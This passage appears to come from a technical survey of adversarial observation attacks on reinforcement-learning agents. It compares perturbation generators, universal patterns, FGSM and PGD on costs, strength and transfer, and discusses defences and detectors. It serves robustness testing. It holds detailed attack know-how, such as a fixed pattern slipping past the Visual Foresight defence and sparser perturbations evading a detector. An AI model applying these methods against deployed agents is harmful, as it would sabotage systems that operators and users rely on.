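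SEBA's training on Atari takes 400,000 queries. SimBA would use that many in 1,000 frames, which is less than one game of Pong. A tester with only query access therefore has much more reason to train a generator than a tester who can use FGSM.

The case for training a generator is weaker if a supplier sets a low query limit. With 100,000 queries, a tester could attack 250 frames with SimBA but could not complete SEBA's published training. A query count also leaves out the 160,000 environment steps that SEBA, unlike SimBA, needs on each robot task. At an assumed 5 ms each, these steps add 13 minutes, and training SEBA's networks takes further time.

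### Costs that speed-up ratios leave out

*Batching.* A GPU can often process 64 observations in little more time than one, so a speed comparison is fair only if both methods use the same batch size. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) instead compares the speeds of iterative attacks at their default batch sizes, which range from 1 to 64.

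The frames of one game arrive in sequence, because each depends on the agent's last action, but a tester can run 64 games in parallel and attack one frame from each at once. In the ideal case, this divides every attack time by 64. Carlini-Wagner then computes the 62,500 perturbations in 98 seconds, less than the 600 seconds of training. The break-even number of inputs rises from 6,000 to 384,000, because the generator saves less time per input, while its training already used batches and takes as long as before. Running games in parallel is the first thing to try when an iterative attack is too slow.

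*Hardware and preparation.* Times from different GPUs are not comparable. A GPU also returns control to the program before it has finished computing, so a script that does not wait for the result will record too short a time, which can seriously distort a figure as small as 0.1 ms. Preparation adds to the time per input, and the timings in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* include it for the attacks that prepare each image beforehand. CAG also needs preparation, because its input includes a map of the image regions that matter most to a classifier, and computing the map takes a pass through that classifier.

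*Data collection.* Collecting PGN's 25,000 training frames takes about two minutes from a simulator at 5 ms a step. It takes 28 minutes if the agent can only run at the normal Atari speed of 15 decisions a second. If the tester adds frames from games under attack, each new round adds to the collection time.

T_train should include the time for every training run, including those that failed. Five runs of 600 s raise the break-even number against the 0.1 s attack from 6,000 to 30,000. Failed runs can add a lot of training time when an attacker learns by trial and error. In Sun and colleagues' work with OPTIMAL, one setting out of 216 produced a strong attack.

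*Budgets and targets.* A generator learns perturbations for one budget. A tester can scale the generator's output to another budget, but the result may be weaker than that of a generator trained for that budget. Training one generator for each of five budgets takes 50 minutes in the example above, which reduces the advantage over Carlini-Wagner from tenfold to about twofold. Targeted attacks also multiply the training time if each target action needs its own generator, by up to 18 times in an Atari game. Phan and colleagues avoid this by including the target in the generator's input. Their single network for 1,000 image classes takes up 222 MB, compared with about 30 GB for 1,000 separate networks.

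A generator retrained for a new policy has to save enough time on that policy to make up for its training. Suppose an engineer saves 100 versions of a policy during training and tests each over ten games of 1,250 frames. Computing the perturbations with FGSM takes 16 seconds per version, or 27 minutes in all. Training a new generator for every version takes almost 17 hours in total, about half the roughly 35 hours that Carlini-Wagner would take. Training would take less time if a generator trained on an early version still worked on later ones.

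## One fixed perturbation for every observation

A universal perturbation is a single pattern added to every observation. It needs no generator, and the attacker only has to perform an addition at each step of the game. Computing the pattern takes seconds to minutes for an Atari agent, but the attacker cannot adapt it to what is on the screen.

### Averaging gradients over a few frames

The simplest way to compute such a pattern extends FGSM. Xiao and colleagues take the gradient of the attack loss on each of *k* frames, average the results and keep the sign:

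δ = ε · sign( (1/k) Σᵢ ∇J(sᵢ) ).

They expected one fixed pattern to work because consecutive frames of a game are highly correlated. In their version, the attacker computes the pattern from the opening frames of an episode and adds it to all the later ones. A random pattern added in the same way was ineffective.

The number of frames needed to compute the perturbation depends on the task. In the driving simulator TORCS, a pattern from the first 10 frames was unreliable, while 60 frames gave a reasonably strong attack. In Pong, 10 were enough, and in the racing game Enduro, 160 worked better than 60. The attacker can also use only the 20% of those frames on which the agent's Q-values vary most between actions, which leaves two frames in Pong. On TORCS, this worked better than using the 20% with the smallest variance. Xiao and colleagues offer a proof that high-variance frames are the better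 ones to attack, but it assumes that a wrong action does more harm on those frames, which is what the proof needs to show.

The method also works without gradients if the policy returns its Q-values. The attacker changes one pixel at a time and measures the effect, which takes about 14,000 queries for an image of 84 by 84 pixels. Sampling mainly from regions with large gradients reduces this to between 1,200 and 6,000. A pattern built from 12 frames therefore requires at most about 72,000 queries, compared with 400,000 to train SEBA's generator on an Atari game. However, SEBA needs only the chosen actions and the rewards.

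### Building a pattern from one recorded game

Tekgul and Marchal's attack does all its computation before the attacked game begins. The attacker first records one game and copies the agent's Q-network. For each recorded stack of frames, the attacker converts the Q-values to probabilities with a softmax and computes their variance. The attacker keeps only the stacks with at least the average variance for the training set, because the choice of action matters most there.

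The pattern starts at zero. The attacker goes through the remaining stacks one by one and checks whether adding the current pattern changes the agent's action. If it doesn't, DeepFool finds the smallest further change that switches the action, and the attacker adds this change to the pattern and clips the result to the budget. A correction for one stack can undo the effect on another, so the attacker may need several passes through the recording. The search stops when the pattern changes the action on 95% of the stacks, or when it reaches a limit on the number of passes.

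The state-wide version, UAP-S, has a different pattern for each of the four frames in the stack, or 28,224 numbers in all. The single-frame version, UAP-O, uses the same 7,056 numbers for every frame. The attacker computes UAP-O by averaging each DeepFool step over the four frames.

This difference matters in live use because UAP-S assigns a separate pattern to each position in the stack. Tekgul and Marchal's agents, as described, fill the stack with four new frames for every decision, so each frame has only one position. In the more common design, a frame stays in the stack for four decisions and moves back one place each time. An attacker who can't rewrite the agent's memory then can't change the frame's pattern to match each new position. UAP-O avoids this problem because it uses the same pattern in every position.

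Tekgul and Marchal also adapt Xiao and colleagues' method by computing the averaged gradient from the recorded game and reusing the pattern in all later games. They call this version OSFW(U).

### Preparation, break-even and the deadline

On Pong with a DQN agent, adding a finished pattern takes 0.027 ms, about a fiftieth of the time for an FGSM step.

| Attack | Preparation | Time per input | Break-even with FGSM |
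|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 1.3 ms | – |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms | about 4,200 inputs |
| UAP-S | 36.4 s | 0.027 ms | about 28,600 |
| UAP-O | 138.3 s | 0.027 ms | about 108,600 |

UAP-S saves 1.273 ms per input, so it takes 28,600 inputs, or 23 games of 1,250 frames, to make up for the 36.4 s of preparation. The preparation time had a standard deviation of 21 s, so the break-even number could easily be anywhere from 12,000 to 45,000 inputs.

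OSFW(U) has an even larger speed advantage when a test covers several budgets. UAP-S and UAP-O need a new search for every budget, because the clipping affects each step of the search. OSFW(U) needs only one computation for all budgets, because the sign of an averaged gradient doesn't depend on ε. In the earlier example of ten games at each of five budgets, OSFW(U) would take about 7 seconds in total, FGSM 81 seconds and UAP-S about three minutes.

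All the attacks in the table, including FGSM, meet the 16.3 ms deadline. FGSM is still hard to use live because it has to alter frames already in the agent's memory. Tekgul and Marchal note that an attacker with write access to that memory could overwrite it and wouldn't need adversarial perturbations. The original averaged-gradient attack computes its pattern during the game and, according to Tekgul and Marchal, misses an average of 102 states before the pattern is ready. Neither problem arises in a simulator that pauses for the attack.

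### Damage at each budget

Tekgul and Marchal attacked DQN, PPO and A2C agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. FGSM was the strongest attack overall, and UAP-S came second in almost every case. With a budget of 0.004, or one grey level, UAP-S cut the return by more than half for all nine agents. UAP-O needed about 0.006 to be effective.

At ε = 0.01, the differences nearly disappear in Pong because most of the attacks already produce the lowest possible score. The differences are clearer in Freeway, where the DQN agent normally scores 34. Its average score fell to 0 under FGSM, 0.5 under OSFW(U), 2.1 under UAP-S and 4.0 under UAP-O. At this budget and two larger ones, OSFW(U) did at least as much damage as UAP-S in both games. One likely reason is that UAP-S looks for small changes and leaves many pixels below the limit, whereas OSFW(U) changes almost every pixel by the full ε. A tester who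 only wants a quick check on an Atari agent can therefore start with OSFW(U), which is also the easiest to program.

The attacks were less efficient on two MuJoCo tasks, Walker2d and Humanoid, where PPO agents control simulated bodies. FGSM did the most damage in Humanoid, while in Walker2d the universal perturbation did more than FGSM at budgets of 0.12 and above. But all of the attacks needed a budget of about 0.2 to mislead the agents effectively, because they lowered the critic's estimate of the state's value, which does not necessarily change the action. The Walker2d result therefore compares two attacks that both used a poor loss. Tekgul and Marchal suggest maximising the change in the agent's action probabilities instead, but did not test this.

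The pseudocode for these tasks also has a condition reversed. It searches for a further change only if the pattern has already lowered the value by the required margin. A pattern that starts at zero never meets this condition, so a literal implementation returns zero and makes every policy look robust.

### Agents with a defence

Two defences gave very different results depending on the attack. Visual Foresight predicts the current frame from the previous three frames and the agent's actions. If the Q-values for the predicted and received frames differ by more than a threshold, the agent acts on the prediction. The other is the robust training method of Zhang and colleagues, used here with a training budget of 1/255. The table shows the average Pong score of DQN agents over ten games. All the agents score 21 without an attack.

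| Budget | Defence | FGSM | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | −21.0 | −21.0 | −19.8 | −21.0 |
| 0.01 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −21.0 |
| 0.01 | Robust training | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.02 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | 9.4 | 5.3 | −20.5 |
| 0.02 | Robust training | −14.6 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |

With a budget of 0.01, Visual Foresight restores a perfect score under FGSM but makes no difference under OSFW(U). A tester who ran only FGSM, the strongest attack on the undefended agents, would conclude that the defence works. OSFW(U) probably evades it because the same fixed pattern is also present in the earlier frames, so the frame predicted from them can contain it too. The Q-values for the predicted and actual frames then agree, although both are wrong. An FGSM perturbation is harder to predict because it changes from frame to frame.

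The robustly trained agents withstood every attack at 0.01, two and a half times their training budget, but lost badly to all of them at 0.02. In Freeway, similar agents scored more than 29 at 0.02 and about 21 at 0.05. Tekgul and Marchal did not run PGD or Carlini-Wagner against the defended agents, so the perfect scores at 0.01 don't rule out that a stronger attack would succeed.

Tekgul and Marchal also propose a detector, AD³, that monitors the agent's actions rather than the images. It learns from normal games how often each action follows another, and raises an alarm when the current game departs too far from that pattern. In Pong it caught every attack without a false alarm. It did less well in Breakout, where an attacked game often ends before the detector has recorded enough actions. An alarm lets the operator stop the agent but does not restore its score, and an attacker who perturbs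 fewer frames may avoid detection.

### One pattern for each action

*CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) computes a separate pattern for each action. During the game, the attacker's own policy chooses the action the victim should take, and the attacker adds the matching pattern to the newest frame. The attack needs no gradients at run time and no access to stored frames.

For each action *a*, the attacker records 10,000 observations and looks for the pattern δₐ that maximises the average of

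log π(a | s + δₐ) − α‖δₐ‖₂,

with δₐ added only to the newest frame in *s* and no pixel changing by more than ε. The α term keeps the pattern faint. The published formula has a plus sign in front of it, which would reward large patterns instead.

To test how much control this gives, Hussenot and colleagues made DQN agents follow the choices of Rainbow, a better player, in three Atari games. If the attack works, the DQN agent's score should rise to Rainbow's. The best patterns produced the intended action more than 99% of the time, and the DQN agents' scores matched Rainbow's. Nearly complete control was necessary. In Space Invaders, the score never reached Rainbow's when the attack controlled 85% of actions.

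A version of FGSM that also changed only the newest frame reached about 75% at most in Space Invaders and never matched Rainbow's score. FGSM takes one gradient step per frame, while CopyCAT optimises each pattern over many steps, so this doesn't mean that fixed patterns are inherently stronger. An equally thorough search on every frame could not do worse. Against untrained networks, FGSM did at least as well as CopyCAT.

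The FGSM baseline also shows that an attacker can avoid the memory problem by perturbing only the newest frame. *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin) reports that a single constant pattern remains effective for untargeted attacks of this kind.

With a set of patterns instead of just one, the attacker can choose a pattern to suit the situation. For instance, the attacker could train a policy to pick the most harmful sequence of actions, as PA-AD's director does, and use stored patterns in place of PA-AD's gradient step.

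### When one pattern is enough

A fixed pattern works to the extent that the gradients on different frames agree. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the preferred action's lead on frame *i*, and ḡ the average of these gradients. If the network is roughly linear, FGSM lowers the lead by ε‖gᵢ‖₁ on each frame, while the best fixed pattern lowers it by ε‖ḡ‖₁ on average. The ratio of ‖ḡ‖₁ to the average of ‖gᵢ‖₁ is therefore roughly the fraction of FGSM's average effect that a fixed pattern can achieve. A tester can compute it from the same gradients that OSFW(U) uses.

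Even slight agreement is enough for a strong attack. If all gradients have the same size and each pixel's gradient has its more common sign on 60% of the frames, the ratio is only 0.2. In the earlier example where FGSM moved an output by 0.28, the fixed pattern would move it by 0.056 on average, still about 34 times as far as random noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) found that the directions to which Atari policies are most sensitive are correlated even between different games, so some agreement between frames of the same game is likely.

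The gradients should agree less when the observations vary more. Tekgul and Marchal tried OSFW(U) on an image classifier, using unrelated photographs, and it changed at most 30% of the answers. The original method behind UAP-S had changed 78%. UAP-S corrects its pattern for each input whose output has not yet changed, which helps when the gradients largely cancel out.

The policy's design and the task also make a difference. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked robot-arm policies trained by imitating people instead of by reinforcement. They computed one pattern per policy by repeated gradient steps on the average loss, with a budget of 16 grey levels. For a policy trained by plain imitation, the success rate at lifting a cube fell from 0.97 to 0.07. For a diffusion policy, which builds its action by removing noise in several steps, the success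 rate at moving a can fell from 0.97 to zero. Its success rate at lifting the cube fell less, from 1.00 to 0.47, because that task is easier and leaves more room for error.

The most resistant policy in the lifting task was implicit behaviour cloning, whose success rate fell only from 76% to 69%. It samples many candidate actions and takes the one its network scores best, and Kalra and colleagues suspect that this sampling protects it from a fixed pattern. At such a large budget, the direction of the change explains less of the damage, since random patterns alone cut another policy's success rate from 95% to 41%.

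A single pattern, like a generator that receives only noise, fails most clearly when the attacker needs opposite effects on different frames. In an Atari game, though, using one pattern per action can provide much of the benefit of a generator that receives the observation.

Run time is rarely a reason to prefer a fixed pattern to a generator. If the agent and the emulator together take 0.4 ms a step, a generator that takes 0.1 ms brings the step to 0.50 ms, compared with 0.43 ms for a fixed pattern. The generator's training time matters more, so it makes sense to try OSFW(U) first and compare its effect on the return with FGSM's at the same budget. If the fixed pattern already brings the return to its minimum, a generator can't improve on it at that budget. If FGSM does much more damage, the best perturbation depends on the observation, and a generator may be worth training if the test is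 large enough to justify the training time.

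## What is lost in attack strength and transfer

A generator produces each perturbation in one pass, whereas PGD searches for it, and some of the generator's perturbations will be weaker than PGD's. This matters only if they reduce the agent's return by less. A generator may also be weaker against a policy it was not trained on.

### Measuring the amortisation gap

For one observation *s*, the amortisation gap is

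gap(s) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(s + δ) − J(s + G(s)),

where J is the attack loss and G the generator. A tester can only estimate the maximum, by running PGD with many steps and several restarts and keeping the best result. The estimated gap is too low whenever PGD misses the best perturbation, and it is negative if the generator finds a better one than PGD.

Comparing the average gap on different sets of frames helps identify its cause. Suppose the gap, measured by how much a perturbation cuts the preferred action's lead, averages 0.02 on the training frames, 0.03 on frames from new games without an attack, and 0.10 on frames from attacked games. The 0.02 comes from a generator that is too small or incompletely trained. The extra 0.01 comes from slight overfitting to the training frames. The remaining 0.07 comes from drift, because attacked games contain positions that the training frames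 lack. In this example, adding training frames from attacked games would help much more than using a larger generator.

A generator that raises the loss less than a gradient attack is just as effective if it still changes the action. In the earlier linear example, FGSM with a budget of 0.001 moved an output by 0.28. A generator with 60% of that effect moves it by 0.168, so it fails where FGSM succeeds only on frames where the preferred action leads by between 0.168 and 0.28. With a budget of 0.01, that range is 1.68 to 2.8, and the agent may never have a lead that large. A large budget can therefore make a weaker generator look as strong as PGD. Comparing the budgets that the two attacks need for the same damage is more informative. In this example, the generator needs 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times the budget of FGSM.

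Missing information can also cause a gap. Some agents act on a running memory of past frames, and a generator that receives only the current frame can't adapt to that memory. The attacker can reduce this part of the gap by giving the generator several past frames, or the memory itself if it is accessible.

### How far attacked games drift

Korkmaz's 2024 study of sensitive directions suggests that drift varies greatly between games. In Freeway, the main direction from a second ordinary game scored 0.99 on her scale from 0 to 1, and directions from attacked games scored between 0.69 and 0.95. In BankHeist, the score fell from 0.84 for an ordinary game to between 0.17 and 0.34 for attacked games. A generator trained only on ordinary play should therefore keep more of its strength in Freeway than in BankHeist. These scores probably overstate the problem, because Korkmaz computed the directions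 from frames that already contained the perturbation, while a generator receives each frame before it is perturbed.

Drift may also partly correct itself. When a generator fails in an unfamiliar position, the agent plays well again and tends to return to positions where the generator works. A tester can check this by plotting the gap against time elapsed in the episode. If the gap keeps growing, the generator needs training frames from later in attacked games.

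A generator's occasional failures can weaken an attack more when the agent has memory. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents of the Dreamer family, which plan with a learned model of their environment and carry a memory from frame to frame. Perturbing every other frame still did substantial damage, but perturbing every fourth or sixth frame had an effect close to the random baseline. Clean frames evidently let the agent correct its memory, so a generator that works on only a quarter of the frames might achieve very little against such an agent.

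Attacks on the first half of an episode generally did more damage than attacks on the second half, although both covered the same number of frames. This is a problem for a generator trained on whole episodes, because few of its training frames come from the opening. In a game of 1,250 frames, the first 50 make up 4% of the data. The attacker can correct for this by sampling opening frames more often during training.

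### Why a generator can still beat PGD

A generator trained on the return differs from PGD with a per-frame loss in its objective as well as in how well it optimises.

Suppose an attacker can make an agent lose 1 point immediately, after which the agent is safe. If the attacker leaves that frame alone, the agent enters a corridor where one successful perturbation makes it lose 10 points. PGD with a per-frame loss attacks the first frame, so the agent loses 1 point. A generator trained on the return can learn to wait for the corridor. Even if its perturbation there works only 60% of the time, the agent loses 6 points on average, six times as many as under PGD, although PGD is the better optimiser. This may partly explain why *SEBA*'s generator did more damage than a gradient attack on most of the robot tasks.

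A crude attack can also win by pushing the agent consistently towards one action. In her 2021 study, Korkmaz computed a perturbation from one random frame and added it to every frame of another episode. She measured its impact as

(normal score − attacked score) / (normal score − lowest score),

where the lowest score comes from always choosing the worst action. In James Bond, a fixed perturbation computed with the elastic-net attack had an impact of 0.61, while a new elastic-net perturbation for each frame had an impact of only 0.10. The fixed one pushed many different choices towards the same action, which stopped the agent from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. The per-frame attack caused a different action each time. In Crazy Climber, the fixed perturbation kept the agent stuck in one place, and its impact was 0.98 compared with 0.75.

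This advantage depends on the attack. With elastic-net perturbations, the fixed version had more impact in five of the six games, though only marginally in Pong. With Carlini-Wagner perturbations, it had more impact only in Crazy Climber.

A tester can separate the effect of the objective from that of the optimiser by running PGD towards the actions the generator chooses. On each frame, the target is the action the generator's perturbation was meant to cause, if that is known, or otherwise the action it does cause. If PGD with these targets reduces the return more than the generator does, the generator is losing strength through poor optimisation. If it reduces the return much more than ordinary PGD does, the generator has the better objective.

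PGD itself may miss effective perturbations within the budget. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning that resisted PGD. Yet perturbations computed on an ordinary classifier cut the accuracy of one of them to 8.29%. PGD had missed effective perturbations, so its result was a poor estimate of the worst case. This failure is less likely with ordinary Atari agents, because gradient attacks work well on them. But if a perturbation borrowed from another policy does more damage than PGD at the same budget, the tester should fix PGD before using it to judge a generator.

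### PGN's scores against PGD

Li and colleagues compared PGN with FGSM, 50-step PGD and Carlini-Wagner on four DQN agents, perturbing every frame. The table shows the average score over ten episodes.

| Attack | Pong | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 2,155 | 719 | 5,460 |
| Carlini-Wagner | −17.5 | 982 | 465.5 | 520 |
| FGSM | −21.0 | 519 | 258.5 | 225 |
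| PGD | −21.0 | 222 | 179 | 35 |
| Targeted PGN, autoencoder (T-PGNA) | −21.0 | 210 | 285 | 125 |
| Targeted PGN, GAN-style (T-PGNG) | −20.9 | 315 | 182.5 | 70 |
| Untargeted PGN, autoencoder (U-PGNA) | −21.0 | 2,144 | 499.5 | 4,390 |
| Untargeted PGN, GAN-style (U-PGNG) | 13.6 | 1,600 | 547 | 4,465 |

The targeted generators roughly matched PGD. In Ms. Pac-Man, T-PGNA left the agent with 210 points and PGD left it with 222, which is not a meaningful difference over ten episodes. In Q\*bert, PGD was stronger, but both targeted generators still removed more than 97% of the normal score. The largest shortfall was in Space Invaders, where T-PGNA removed 60% of the score and PGD removed 75%, though T-PGNG came within four points of PGD. Outside Pong, the targeted generators did more damage than FGSM in five of six comparisons, so they offered more than a faster one-step attack.

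The untargeted versions mostly failed. U-PGNA left the agent with 2,144 of its normal 2,155 points in Ms. Pac-Man and 4,390 of 5,460 in Q\*bert. Since the targeted versions succeeded with the same two network designs, the likely cause is the untargeted loss, which rewards raising the preferred action's Q-value as well as lowering it. In Pong, U-PGNA reduced the score to −21 and U-PGNG only to 13.6, as one might expect if training can move the Q-value in either direction.

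The gap is clearer in how often each attack changed the agent's action. In Space Invaders, PGD changed every action, while T-PGNA left 32.6% unchanged and T-PGNG 30.6%. In Q\*bert, PGD again changed every action, while T-PGNA left 11.9% unchanged and T-PGNG 19.8%. Targeted PGN is trained to make the agent take its worst action, so an unchanged action normally means that the perturbation failed. Yet T-PGNG did almost as much damage as PGD in Space Invaders, and it may have failed mainly on frames where the choice of action mattered little. If PGD used the usual untargeted loss, T-PGNG may also have made up for its failures by pushing the agent towards its worst action on other frames.

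### Perturbations of uncertain size

This comparison measures the amortisation gap only if PGD and PGN had the same budget, and the published figures leave it unclear whether they did. The stated limits conflict. Li and colleagues give 0.1 as the ℓ2 limit for every attack, but FGSM with a budget of 0.1 per pixel can reach an ℓ2 norm of 16.8. The reported signal-to-noise ratios are between 6 and 24 decibels, far below the 64 decibels that an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 implies.

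If pixels range from 0 to 1, a ratio of P decibels corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) change of 10^(−P/20) per pixel. The table shows this change for each attack.

| Attack | Pong | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| PGD | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| T-PGNA | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| T-PGNG | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

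If the reported sizes are taken literally, PGD's perturbations were 1.5 to 4 times as large as T-PGNA's, which would make T-PGNA the more efficient attack. But PGD would then have changed a typical pixel by at least a third of the range from black to white. Changes that large could hide much of the game from the agent, and random noise of the same size might do similar damage.

The FGSM row suggests that the measurements are unreliable. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, so its values should be similar in all four games and never exceed 0.1, but they vary by a factor of four. A single mistake in scaling the pixels can't explain this variation, because it would multiply all four values by the same number.

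Li and colleagues' scores therefore show that a trained generator can ruin a DQN agent's play, but not how much weaker its attacks are than PGD's. Measuring that would require repeating the test at several enforced perturbation budgets, including some at which PGD leaves the agent with part of its score. Testing random noise at each budget would show how much of the damage comes from the perturbation's size alone.

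### An index that rewards weak attacks

Li and colleagues argue that people watching an agent notice strange actions more readily than altered pixels. They therefore measure stealth by the action consistency ratio (ACR), the number of steps on which the attack leaves the action unchanged divided by the total number of steps. They combine it with the damage and the image quality in a single index:

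AR = 0.5 · ΔR + 0.49 · ACR + 0.01 · PSNR.

ΔR is the fall in score as a fraction of the largest possible fall, and PSNR is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. The lowest possible score is −21 in Pong, and Li and colleagues set it to 0 in the other games.

In Space Invaders, PGD reduced the score to 179 and T-PGNA to 285, but the index ranks T-PGNA far higher.

| Attack | Score | Damage term | ACR term | PSNR term | Total |
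|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 179 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| T-PGNA | 285 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 465.5 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Li and colleagues report T-PGNA's total as 0.69, slightly more than their formula gives. Carlini-Wagner and PGD have the same total, although Carlini-Wagner left the agent with more than twice as many points.

An attack that has no effect leaves every action unchanged, which raises its ACR. Li and colleagues recognise this and exclude the untargeted generators from the ranking as too weak. U-PGNA took away only 11 of 2,155 points in Ms. Pac-Man, but the same formula would give it 0.65, compared with 0.53 for PGD. An attack that adds no perturbation would get 0.49 for its actions and, with the PSNR capped at 100 (the top of the range that Li and colleagues give), 1.00 for image quality. Its total of 1.49 would be more than twice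 the highest value they report, 0.70.

A low ACR also does not guarantee a large drop in score. In Ms. Pac-Man, Carlini-Wagner and PGD both changed every action, but the agent scored 982 under one and 222 under the other.

When the agent's actions are monitored, the ACR can still help in choosing between attacks that do equal damage. T-PGNG and PGD reduced the Space Invaders score to almost the same level, but T-PGNG left nearly a third of the actions unchanged. A test report should give the return, the perturbation size and the ACR separately, so that a high value of one can't hide a poor value of another.

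### Refining a fast first guess

A tester with access to gradients can start a few PGD steps from the generator's output. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea on image classifiers. For each pair of original and target classes, it attacked a set of images in advance and chose the perturbation that correlated most strongly with the others. PGD or Carlini-Wagner then started from that perturbation. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after PGD from three starting points, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

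| Images | PGD steps | Start from zero | Random start | Prepared start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 84.9% | 47.0% | 13.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 40 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1 | 71.7% | 62.1% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 3 | 34.4% | 28.1% | 20.9% |

The prepared start helps most when PGD has few steps, and the advantage disappears once PGD has enough steps to succeed from any start. The step size exaggerates some of the differences. On CIFAR-10, one step from zero uses only about a quarter of the budget, whereas the prepared pattern is already a finished perturbation, so FGSM with the full budget would have been a fairer one-step comparison. The step size affects the comparison with a random start less, and there the prepared pattern still does better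 in every row where PGD hasn't already reduced the accuracy to zero.

The patterns in *ROOM* are fixed, so a generator that adapts to the observation might provide a better starting point. For a policy, the attacker would start PGD at the generator's output, δ₀ = G(s), and keep whichever perturbation gives the highest loss, including δ₀, so that refinement never lowers the loss. With a generator that takes 0.1 ms and gradient steps that take 1.3 ms each, three refinement steps bring the total to 4 ms per input, compared with 65 ms for PGD with 50 steps. Starting from the generator's output also avoids the zero gradient of the KL loss at the unaltered observation.

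The amortisation gap on that frame is at least as large as the improvement over δ₀. If three PGD steps hardly raise the loss, the generator may already be close to the best perturbation, or PGD may be stuck near a poor one. Running PGD from a random point on a sample of frames helps distinguish these two cases.

Refining the output of a generator trained on the return requires a different loss. Ordinary PGD's loss would favor changing the agent's action on every frame, including frames the generator had learned to leave alone. The tester can instead use PGD to raise the probability of the action the generator's perturbation already causes. *ROOM* reports results only for image classifiers, so how much refinement helps against policies has yet to be measured.

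### Moving a perturbation to another policy

Transfer can mean reusing a perturbation or reusing a generator. To reuse a perturbation, the attacker computes it on a source policy and adds it to the target policy's observation. Unless the perturbation is universal, this requires a new gradient attack on the source policy for every frame. To reuse a generator, the attacker runs it on frames from the target policy's games without computing more gradients. The target network differs from the one used to train the generator, and the frames probably differ from the training frames too.

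Huang and colleagues tested how well FGSM perturbations transfer between Atari policies. In one test, the attacker knew the target's training algorithm and architecture but used a policy trained from a different random initialization. In a harder test, the attacker used a policy trained with a different algorithm. Perturbations computed on the target itself did the most damage, followed by those from a policy trained with the same algorithm, then those from a policy trained with a different one. Even transfer between algorithms reduced scores significantly in most games, especially with larger perturbation budgets.

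A linear approximation shows why a larger budget helps. Suppose the source and target gradients have the same sign on 60% of the pixels, and this agreement doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. The matching pixels help the attack and the others work against it, so the transferred FGSM perturbation has 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the effect of one computed on the target, and needs five times the budget to have the same effect.

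Under the ℓ1 limit, perturbations computed on a policy trained with another algorithm were in most cases nearly as effective as those computed on the target policy. These attacks make large changes to a few pixels. In the Pong example, the changed pixels looked like a fake ball, which would probably mislead any policy that follows the ball. Huang and colleagues gave all their policies the same network architecture, so their tests don't show how well perturbations transfer between architectures.

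Transfer also depends on the source policy. Zhang, Tan and colleagues transferred perturbations between their four Dreamer agents on Reacher Easy, a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. They calculated the drop in performance by dividing each agent's average score over budgets from 0 to 0.16 by the maximum of 1,000 and subtracting the result from 1. Perturbations from Dreamer-InfoNCE caused an average drop of about 0.76 in the other three agents, while those from the original Dreamer caused about 0.55. Attacks on the value estimate or on the randomness of the policy's choices transferred best, and attacks on the world model's consistency transferred worst.

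These drops overstate the effect of transfer, because an agent that scores 950 without an attack already has a drop of 0.05. Random noise might also do considerable damage at the largest budget, which is about 41 grey levels. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested transfer on only one task, so the ranking of the agents may not hold on other tasks.

Kalra and colleagues tested universal perturbations across robot-arm policies trained by imitation. Perturbations transferred between algorithms reduced task success by up to 88% on a cube-lifting task and up to 99% on a can-moving task, but the drop was smaller for other pairs of algorithms. A perturbation computed on a diffusion policy made a plain imitation policy fail but had limited effect on VQ-BET, a transformer-based policy. Some of the damage may again come from the large budget.

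Other recent results are consistent with this but omit much of the detail a tester needs. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) reports reasonable transfer between four network-intrusion detectors trained by reinforcement learning. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work by Fan and colleagues in which attacks built on A2C policies greatly reduced the returns of other algorithms but needed to perturb more frames.

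An attacker can also transfer knowledge of the task and build a new attack from it. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) uses recordings of a safe policy to learn the safety constraint, the dynamics and a substitute policy. Recordings of a different policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the target, with a median ratio of 1.03 between the safety costs the attacks caused. But this is a weak baseline, because attacks built from the target's own recordings beat random perturbations in only 19 of 33 comparisons. The experiments did not cover transfer to other tasks or dynamics.

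### Other games and robustly trained policies

Some perturbations even transfer between games. In a 2021 study, Korkmaz took a perturbation from one frame of one game and added it throughout another. With the elastic-net attack, the impact ranged from 0.31 in Time Pilot to 0.99 in Crazy Climber, compared with at most 0.08 for random noise of the same size. Carlini-Wagner perturbations transferred less reliably, with an impact above 0.9 in RoadRunner and Pong but below 0.04 in three of the other four games. This may be because Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, so its result may depend more on the details of the original frame.

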